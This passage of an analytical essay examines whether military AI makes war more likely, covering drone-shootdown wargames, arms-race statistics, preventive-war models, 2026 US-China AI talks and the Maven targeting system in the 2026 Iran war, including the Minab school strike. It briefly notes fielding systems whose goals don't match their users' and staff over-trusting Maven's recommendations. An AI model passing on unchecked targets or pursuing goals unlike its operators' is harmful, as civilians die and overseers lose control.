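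*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes the best-known test, a set of wargames held at Harvard University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017. In the scenario, the United States is helping Dakastan, a fictional ally, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia then shoots down an American surveillance aircraft over Dakastan, and most of the wreckage falls on Katunia's side of the border.

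Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response. The teams received the same scenario except for the details of the aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four Americans on board had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and two also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

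The discussions support Lin-Greenberg's explanation. People on the teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite another attack, and one team threatened to use force if it happened again. The teams that had lost a crew also feared a wider war, and tried to choose targets where a strike would kill few people. But they thought sanctions or a protest would be too weak a response to the deaths of Americans.

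Lin-Greenberg (2022) points out in *Wargame of Drones* that seven games are too few for most statistics, but the result is still unlikely to be luck. Suppose that three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whether or not the aircraft they lost had a crew. There are 35 equally likely ways to choose which three teams lose a crew, so the chance of choosing exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

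A larger survey supports the finding. Lin-Greenberg gave 158 American officers a similar scenario and asked them to choose a response, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Having a person on board therefore seems to matter even if that person doesn't die.

Presidents might not behave like these officers, since they answer to voters and have more to lose from a war. The participants also all played Americans, and other countries may respond differently.

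The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans, 263 Indians and 656 people with an interest in military affairs about a territorial dispute for its report *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017). Among the Americans, 64% would shoot down the rival's next military aircraft if the rival had shot down one of their crewed planes, but only 23% would do so if they had lost a drone. Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and the type of aircraft made no significant difference to them. CNAS suggests that this may be because of India's long history of border clashes with Pakistan.

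### The shootdowns of 2015 and 2019

Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 closely resemble Lin-Greenberg's experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing one and took no visible action. The next month, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

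The two incidents involved the same countries and the same border only weeks apart, which rules out many other explanations. But a jet is more valuable than a small drone, and a second shootdown may anger a government more than a first. Russia also limited its response and did not attack Turkey itself, which belongs to NATO.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Because the drone was so expensive, the episode is good evidence that leaders care more about crews than about equipment.

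Trump had, however, been preparing to bomb three Iranian sites. He said he called off the attack ten minutes beforehand because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, and a week after the rocket attack an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops. The two governments had avoided fighting over the loss of a drone, but they came close to war after people were killed.

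Deaths don't always lead to strikes either. When North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States assembled a large force nearby but did not attack. Every team that lost a crew in the wargames proposed strikes, so the wargames may exaggerate how much losing a crew raises the risk of war.

Drones can also provoke the country they fly over. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (Woodhams and Borrie, 2018) describes how an Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria in February 2018. Israel shot it down and bombed Iranian equipment in Syria that it believed had launched the drone. During those raids, Israel lost an F-16 fighter jet, apparently to a Syrian missile. Iran had risked none of its own people by sending the drone, but Israel still saw the flight as an attack on its territory and retaliated.

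Woodhams and Borrie, who wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, point out that a government often can't tell whether an approaching drone is armed, and may assume that it is. It also may not know whether anyone sent the drone on purpose. When an Indian drone crossed into territory controlled by China in 2017, China called it an invasion of its airspace, while India said it had lost control of the drone because of a technical fault. The two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. Blaming a malfunction can give both governments an excuse to calm down, but only if the one whose airspace was entered believes the explanation.

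### More incidents but fewer reprisals

Lin-Greenberg said in a talk at Boston University that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to a summary in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026). Whether that makes the world safer depends on how much more frequent and how much less intense conflicts become.

The CNAS survey allows a rough calculation. Among the Americans, 52% would send a drone into the disputed area, compared with about 42% who would send a crewed aircraft. If the rival sent a drone, 72% would shoot it down, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. Treating these shares as probabilities, along with the shares who would escalate, gives:

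| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| A state sends the aircraft | 52% | 42% |
| The rival shoots it down | 72% | 45% |
| The first state escalates | 23% | 64% |
| Chance of a shootdown in each dispute | 37% | 19% |
| Chance of escalation in each dispute | 9% | 12% |

On these figures, drones double the number of shootdowns but cut escalation by about a quarter. The percentages are only illustrative, because support for an action in a survey is a poor measure of how likely a government is to take it. The reduction in escalation would disappear if states flew drones 40% more often than the survey implies, or if the chance of escalation after losing a drone were 32% instead of 23%. The latter is quite possible in countries where people are as ready to escalate as the Indians in the survey.

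Governments may learn that they can shoot down drones without reprisal, and so shoot down more of them. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. The drones' owner may eventually feel that it has to respond. Lin-Greenberg expects this to happen sooner for states with few drones, because each loss weakens them more.

Who the opponents are probably matters more than the averages. Between two well-armed states, a small incident can lead to a terrible war, so even a modest fall in the chance of escalation could be worth many extra shootdowns. A weak state or an armed group often can't escalate much. Restraint after a shootdown does little for people in places like north-west Pakistan, where militants could rarely shoot down American drones and the main effect of using drones was more strikes. The casualty argument is therefore more convincing for attacks by strong states on weak opponents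 than for crises between equals.

More frequent use of force isn't always harmful. A government that can intervene without risking its troops may be more willing to stop a massacre or defend an ally, and its threats may be easier to believe. The lack of risk to its troops also makes it easier to join another country's civil war. The surveys measure only willingness to use force, not whether the causes are good.

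### From lost drones to autonomous armies

Most of the evidence on restraint comes from unarmed surveillance drones that one state lost during a crisis. Governments may not show the same restraint when they lose autonomous forces in a war.

A state can lose one surveillance drone without becoming easier to invade. In the wargames, a participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and the United States had many others. If a country relied on autonomous weapons to defend its border, losing several hundred in a night could leave it exposed even if nobody died. It would have a strong military reason to strike back before the enemy advanced, whether or not the public was angry.

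A government that loses only remote-controlled equipment may show restraint, but armed machines also kill people. If an autonomous weapon destroys a manned air defence site, its owner may feel no need for revenge, but the other side has lost soldiers and has reason to retaliate. Iran retaliated after a US drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, even though the drone's pilot was never in danger. Autonomous weapons could reduce anger on both sides only if they mostly fought each other.

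Two largely automated armies might fight for a while by destroying only each other's machines, but wars end when one side can no longer bear its losses or resist. If losing machines doesn't hurt either government enough to make it give in, each has a reason to attack something that matters more, such as factories, power stations, command posts or cities, all of which contain people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make this argument about weak states that turn to terrorism, but it also applies to a strong state in a long war.

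Denying involvement would also be harder. Russia could deny owning the drone that Turkey shot down in 2015 because it was a single aircraft with nobody on board. No government could deny sending thousands of weapons across a border. And if a government has promised voters victory without casualties and its machines are losing, it has to choose between accepting defeat and sending the soldiers it had hoped to spare.

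## Arms races and shifts in power

Military AI could make war more likely even before any army uses it. A government that sees a rival arming may arm faster itself, or attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Hegseth has already called military AI "a race" in which "speed wins", according to the legal news site Lawfare.

### Whether there is an AI arms race

In an arms race, rival states build up their forces unusually fast, each responding to the other. Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military AI competition doesn't fit this description, using a test devised by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. The test also requires that the growth result from rivalry between states of roughly equal strength. Scharre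 accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on rivalry and strength, but finds their AI spending far too small to count as an arms race. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget.

Scharre also thinks AI is more like electricity than missiles, because it is a general-purpose technology. Private companies do most of the investing, and most of their money doesn't go into weapons. In a later interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", won by the army that learns to use the technology best.

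American spending has since grown a great deal. The Pentagon has requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal 2027, about 4% of the $1.5 trillion military budget that President Trump called for in January 2026. That budget would be about 50% larger than the previous one, well past Wallace's threshold. But it is only a request, and a one-year jump is weaker evidence of a race than several years of fast growth.

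China's official military budget has grown by about 7% a year since 2022, faster than the rate Wallace considered normal but below 10%. China publishes no figure for military AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on it, but that estimate is now too old to compare with American plans. Global military spending rose by 41% in the decade to 2025, or about 3.5% a year, which is slightly below Wallace's normal rate.

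Total budgets may be the wrong measure, however. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed mainly in battleships, and their race damaged relations between them even though both also spent heavily on other things. Money committed under US federal AI contracts has grown severalfold in a few years, so a test based only on AI would give a different result for the United States.

AI could also speed up an arms race in conventional weapons. In *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), Javed (2026) argues that an army that finds targets faster will want more missiles and drones to hit them. After the war with Iran, the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in production of Tomahawk cruise missiles. Javed concedes there is no evidence that targeting software caused this demand, and any long bombing campaign would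 have emptied the stockpile.

The case for an arms race mainly lacks evidence about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to AI that surpasses human intelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies linked to the United States created almost all of the story of such a race. Some of them would profit from the spending it justifies. But China could start racing if it comes to believe the story. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that there are enough AI statistics to support any account of who is ahead if they are selected carefully.

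Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to feel safer makes another feel less safe. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, explains that this gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because other states are more likely to see a build-up as a threat. Much military AI makes the problem hard to avoid. Software that finds approaching tanks can also find targets for an invasion, and a neighbour can't tell which use the buyer intends.

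A security dilemma can leave both sides worse off even without an arms race. Scharre's example is poison gas, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

Governments in a hurry may also skip tests. The US military rushed its V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Hegseth has said that moving too slowly on AI is riskier than using systems whose goals don't quite match those of their users. If other governments agree, they will put more unreliable systems into service, however fast their budgets grow.

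### What the statistics show

Political scientists have argued since the late 1970s about whether arms races lead to war. The studies that started the argument all asked whether disputes between great powers were more likely to become wars if both sides had been arming quickly beforehand:

| Study | What counted as an arms race | Disputes | War after a race | War without a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
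| Wallace (1979) | A high score when the growth rates of both military budgets are multiplied together | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | Both budgets grew by an average of at least 8% a year for three years | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997), one of several tests | Diehl's definition | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates. The product was meant to be high only if both countries were arming fast. But 25% times 4% gives the same score as 10% times 10%, so one country's build-up could be scored as an arms race even if its rival's budget was growing normally.

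*Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (Diehl, 1983) criticised this index and how Wallace had counted wars. Most of the support for Wallace's finding came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, went to war when a larger war was already under way. With a stricter definition and fewer duplicates, Diehl found no significant link between arms races and war. This result doesn't show that arms races are safe, because the sample contained only 13 of them, and one war more or less would have changed the rate by 8 percentage points.

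Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining different definitions of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the controversial pairs of countries from the world wars made little difference. In the test shown in the table, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Even so, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war.

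All three studies looked only at disputes, so they couldn't detect arms races that prevented disputes. Suppose 100 pairs of states race and 100 do not. The racing pairs are so wary that they have only 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars. The other pairs have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. A study of disputes would find that 30% become wars after a race and 10% without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

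Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected this by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, meaning states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. They counted a race when both rivals increased their military spending or their number of troops by at least 8% a year for three years. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of a deterrent effect.

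Hostility may still explain part of this result, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. Suppose there are 100 very hostile pairs of states and 100 calmer ones. Among the hostile pairs, 60 enter arms races, and the chance of war is 20% whether or not they race. Among the calmer pairs, 10 race, and the chance of war is 2% either way. War then follows about 17% of the races and under 8% of the other cases, even though racing has no effect on the chance of war.

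Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals and modelling disputes and wars separately. But some rivals hate each other more than others do, and spending data can't fully measure that. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) had already called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Nioutsikos thinks the debate has since reached a stalemate, and wants historians to check whether two countries that armed at the same time were arming against each other.

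The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence, which gives defenders of that spending a little support. Together, these studies make it doubtful that arms races keep the peace, and fairly likely that they somewhat increase the danger between states that are already rivals.

The evidence applies only loosely to AI, because it comes from slow build-ups that rivals could watch. It is relevant to the overall military competition between the United States and China, but AI contracts are still a small part of that competition. The old statistics would become much more relevant if AI set off a general build-up by both countries.

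### Why a declining state might attack first

Two governments can agree on all the facts and still go to war if the balance of power between them is about to change. A state that expects to grow weaker may start a preventive war, attacking while its chances of winning are still good.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 now and 300 later, such as a region with growing industry. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but A is developing weapons that will cut B's chance to 0.2. B loses 20 in any war, and whoever wins a war now keeps the prize for good. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × (100 + 300) − 20 = 180 to B.

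If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most 100 now, the whole of the current prize. Later, B could expect only 0.2 × 300 − 20 = 40 from a war, so A will have no reason to offer more than 40. Peace is worth at most 140 to B, and B attacks.

Both sides would do better than in a war if A promised B an extra 50 later. Peace would then be worth 190 to B. A would keep 210, while a war now would leave it with an average of 200 minus its own costs. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, and B knows this. In general, B attacks if

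(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V*₂ > (1 − *p*₁) × *V*₁

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are B's chances of winning now and later, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of the prize now and later. The left side is what B loses by waiting. The right side is the part of the current prize that B couldn't expect to win in a war, and that A can hand over to keep the peace. Here the loss is 90 and A can offer only 50. If B's chance fell by less than about 17 percentage points, A could offer enough. The danger therefore comes from large shifts that happen too quickly for the two sides to adjust in stages.

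The example also assumes that A drives a hard bargain later. If war would cost A 20 as well, A would rather give up 80 than fight. If B could count on getting the full 80, peace would also be worth 180 to B, and it would gain nothing by attacking.

Governments have acted on this reasoning mostly against weaker opponents. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States never did so. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, when neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If states ever attack data centres to stop a rival's AI, the first targets will probably belong to countries that can't retaliate forcefully.

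The theory also has trouble explaining which state attacks. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, point out that it usually predicts an attack by the leading state on one that is catching up, but in 1941 Japan, the rising state, attacked the West. They argue that a rising state may strike first if it depends on imports that its rivals can cut off. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which stopped selling it in the summer of 1941.

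Limits on exports of AI chips put China in a position partly similar to that of a country cut off from oil. The resemblance is weak, because an economy without oil soon stops, while one short of the best chips only falls behind in some industries. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of these chips, but an invasion would probably destroy the factories that China wanted. Still, export controls could make a war over Taiwan slightly more tempting if Chinese leaders saw chips as essential to their security and thought they would soon lose access for good.

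### How far AI could shift the balance

Rendall and colleagues think AI makes states more likely to misjudge the balance of power and to fear decline. AI is harder to count than ships or missile launchers, and developers' tests of their models are imprecise and often misleading. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its networks. Each side could then believe it would win, which would shrink the range of settlements both would accept.

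The balance could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. If such systems designed better versions of themselves, progress could speed up sharply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. In the example above, B's chance of winning might then fall from 0.5 to 0.2 within months. One fear is that the leading state could find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of this could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

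The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. In an essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they change a war, and the slow start of the Pentagon's Replicator programme supports this. Cyberattacks are an exception, because software does not have to be manufactured.

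Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, suggests in *Racing toward clarity* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between great powers more stable. Better analysis could reduce misjudgements, since AI may be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that mislead leaders. But war can also start without misjudgement, as in the example of preventive war, where B makes no error. With perfect information, B would know exactly how much it was about to lose, which could make it more likely to attack.

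Rendall and colleagues also give reasons a preventive war over AI might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Any lead could also be short if secrets were stolen. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

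Nobody can test these arguments against past cases, because no technology has yet improved itself in this way. The arguments apply mainly to the most advanced general models. A contract for targeting software or small drones changes an army's strength more gradually, and rivals can copy much of the technology. But if a government describes its contracts as steps towards permanent dominance, as some American officials have done, its rivals may act on fear of a shift in power that the technology can't yet produce.

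### How small wars could draw in great powers

Great powers can also end up fighting each other over somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this into steps:

great-power wars = *N* × *i* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

*N* is the number of smaller wars in a period, and *i* is the share in which great powers back opposite sides. Of those cases, *e* is the share that push the great powers towards fighting each other, and *d* is how often the great powers de-escalate.

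Suppose, for illustration, that 10 new wars begin in a decade. Great powers take opposite sides in 30% of them, dangerous pressure follows in 10% of those, and diplomacy then prevents a great-power war 95% of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015. If AI raised involvement to 40% and dangerous pressure to 15%, and cut diplomatic success to 90%, the expected number would quadruple to 0.06. The change in diplomacy alone would double it, because failures would rise from 5% to 10%, and the other two changes together would double it again.

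Kempkey and colleagues model indirect effects separately. Small wars may lead great powers to distrust each other or change allies, making later crises more likely even if none of the small wars spreads.

The Cold War is the hardest evidence for Kempkey and colleagues to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars, from Korea to Angola, and none led to open war between them. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but the two governments controlled it, because they had ways to talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, both feared nuclear war and could hold back from their clients' fights. The paper also cites research by Paul Huth, which found that great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to stop an adversary from escalating in 41% of 58 cases.

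A record of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 40 such wars had a 7% chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. And the record is zero only for the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea for almost three years, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as a close call, but political scientists' standard list of great powers includes China from 1950. By that definition, the Korean civil war became a war between great powers, though not a nuclear one.

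AI could draw great powers into more wars, because cheap drones and remotely gathered intelligence let them help a client state without sending troops. An autonomous weapon could then hit another great power's advisers by mistake, and faked videos could make it harder to agree on what happened. A deal could lead to any of these, since the seller usually supplies training, data and repairs as well as the weapon.

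Deals that hide a patron's role may also limit escalation. From 2014 to 2022, Russia used local forces in eastern Ukraine partly so that it could deny involvement. Its confrontation with NATO members became much more dangerous when it invaded openly. AI could also give governments earlier warning of a crisis. For these reasons, Kempkey and colleagues judge it only "somewhat likely" that wars fought through clients will increase the chance of great-power war, and think any increase may be small. Their ratings reflect how confident they are about the direction of a change, not how large it would be.

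Small wars probably speed up the spread of military AI. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange parts and lessons from the war in Ukraine, and China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. It is much less certain that this spread makes a great-power war more likely. Ukraine's drones have inflicted very heavy losses on armoured attacks, and a technology that helps defenders should make invasion less attractive.

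### Whether a frightening technology can keep the peace

Defenders of military AI often appeal to deterrence, and nuclear weapons are their best precedent. The preventive war example shows how a very destructive weapon can deter an attack that would otherwise make sense. If war would cost B 500 instead of 20, attacking now is worth 200 − 500 = −300 to B, so B prefers even a bad peace. Once war costs B more than 100, A can always offer enough to prevent it. If war costs B more than 200, B won't attack even if A offers nothing.

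The record since 1945 is consistent with this. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought openly despite four decades of hostility and one of the largest arms races in history. Other causes may have contributed, including memories of two world wars and a division of Europe that both sides mostly accepted. The period is also too short to prove that deterrence is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026 would still have been 44%.

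Nuclear weapons have been much worse at preventing smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although Israel was widely believed to have the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Leaders evidently doubt that an enemy will use nuclear weapons over a limited attack, and may even feel freer to launch one.

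Other frightening weapons did less to deter war. In the 1930s many Europeans expected bombers to destroy whole cities within days. This fear encouraged Britain and France to give way to Hitler in 1938, but it didn't prevent war a year later. Governments still believed they could survive terrible bombing and win.

Military AI is currently more like the bomber than the nuclear missile. Most AI systems make existing weapons faster or more accurate, and an opponent can hope to jam, copy or outlast them. Armies also have to keep their best software secret, so they can't show it to the world the way countries can show a nuclear weapon by testing it. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, because neither then gains much by striking first. A country with an AI advantage that may disappear in a few months is tempted to use it early.

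AI might also weaken existing deterrence. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and its rival could find and destroy 90 of them in a first strike. The 10 survivors are enough to deter an attack. If better targeting raised the rival's success to 98%, only 2 would survive, and the country would need 500 launchers to keep 10. Javed expects countries with small arsenals to feel this pressure most. They could instead use decoys or move their launchers more often, as Fearon's argument implies, and both are much cheaper than 400 new launchers. But a country that can't tell how good its rival's software is may take these measures and build more launchers too.

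### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments had made one narrow promise before 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

The 2026 talks were broader but produced little in writing. After a September summit, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed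 that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, they haven't said what taking part means. An officer could be required to study the evidence for each strike, or be allowed to approve a list of several hundred targets after a glance. The governments have announced no limits on military AI spending, no weapons bans and no inspections of AI systems. The talks also didn't settle the dispute over chips. The American rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres took effect the same month.

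The incident channel could still be useful. If an autonomous aircraft strays across a border, a quick explanation may keep the other government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Preventing such misunderstandings would raise the rate of successful diplomacy in Kempkey and colleagues' model, but it would not help a government that correctly believes it is falling behind. That government would need verifiable limits on its rival's strength, which are easier to design for large data centres, because they are visible and use a lot of electricity, than for the software on a drone.

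Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with research on how to keep advanced AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do this without trusting the Soviet government, because an accidental launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

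## Faster decisions and machine advice in a crisis

Governments can also end up in a war that none of them wants because leaders misread events or act before anyone has checked the facts. Critics give three reasons why military AI could make this more likely: it leaves people less time to decide, its advice is more aggressive than a human adviser's, and people trust it too much. Each can be true or false on its own. Aggressive advice does little damage unless people act on it, and too much trust can be dangerous even if the system is usually cautious, because people may follow its advice when it is wrong.

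### How Maven chose targets in Iran

The best evidence on speed comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours they hit more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, as O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what the system does:

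1. It gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. For each target, it finds the unit best placed to attack and suggests a route and a weapon.
4. An officer picks a target and a plan by clicking on a screen.
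5. After the attack, it reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though people could spend longer than that on each target because many worked in parallel and planners had listed many of the fixed sites years earlier. The problem is that the software speeds up almost everything except human review. If 20 officers review targets round the clock and each target takes half an hour, they can check 960 a day. If the software proposes 5,000 a day and the army wants to strike them all, the officers have less than six minutes for each.

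An army could hire more reviewers, but the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), found that these teams had shrunk by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. At Central Command, which ran the American campaign, the team went from ten people to one.

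The speed did not end the war. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November, according to O'Connor.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, and other counts are as high as 175. The school had once been part of a military base, and American databases still listed it that way. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and later a website and an entry on Google Maps.

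An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an initial inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by not doing everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

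AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the military used AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. On this account, people missed changes in satellite images that software might well have caught and that a simple internet search would have revealed.

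The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later had taken part in the Pentagon's review, and they said Maven had played a larger role. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Some users expected the system to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

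These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Maven did not create the false record, but it passed the record on in a form that looked ready to use, and some of the people who might have checked it assumed that Maven already had. If the officials are right, the failure happened partly because people trusted the system too much, and the pace of the opening attack left less time to correct the error.

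The Pentagon opened an independent inquiry into the Iran school strike in March but has published none of its findings. A related intelligence review was delayed (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*), and three weeks after the elections it still had not released it. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether anyone carried out an optional check on the intelligence behind the target.

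American forces had also killed civilians by mistake in earlier wars. Lawfare lists two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015, two years before Project Maven began, that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. So one strike on a school cannot show that AI makes errors more common. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to compare rates in Somalia, where the military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterwards. But the rise may not be due to Maven, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the military keeps secret which attacks used the software. The comparison is still evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer.

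A machine detection can lead directly to an attack, as happened in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

All of this concerns how armies fight once a war has begun. The United States and Israel had decided to attack Iran before Maven ranked targets for the opening day, and nothing made public suggests that the software influenced that decision. The war is therefore evidence about how AI affects how destructive wars become, but it provides little evidence about whether AI makes them more likely to start.

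### Time to think

Time matters because leaders often change their minds. In October 1962 most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. After several days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the two governments negotiated an end to the crisis. Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that Soviet forces on the island had short-range nuclear weapons. A decision on the first afternoon might well have started a nuclear war. But time does not guarantee peace, as European governments had more than a month after the assassination in Sarajevo and still went to war in 1914.

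AI does not automatically shorten the time for such arguments. A leader who fears an attack has roughly
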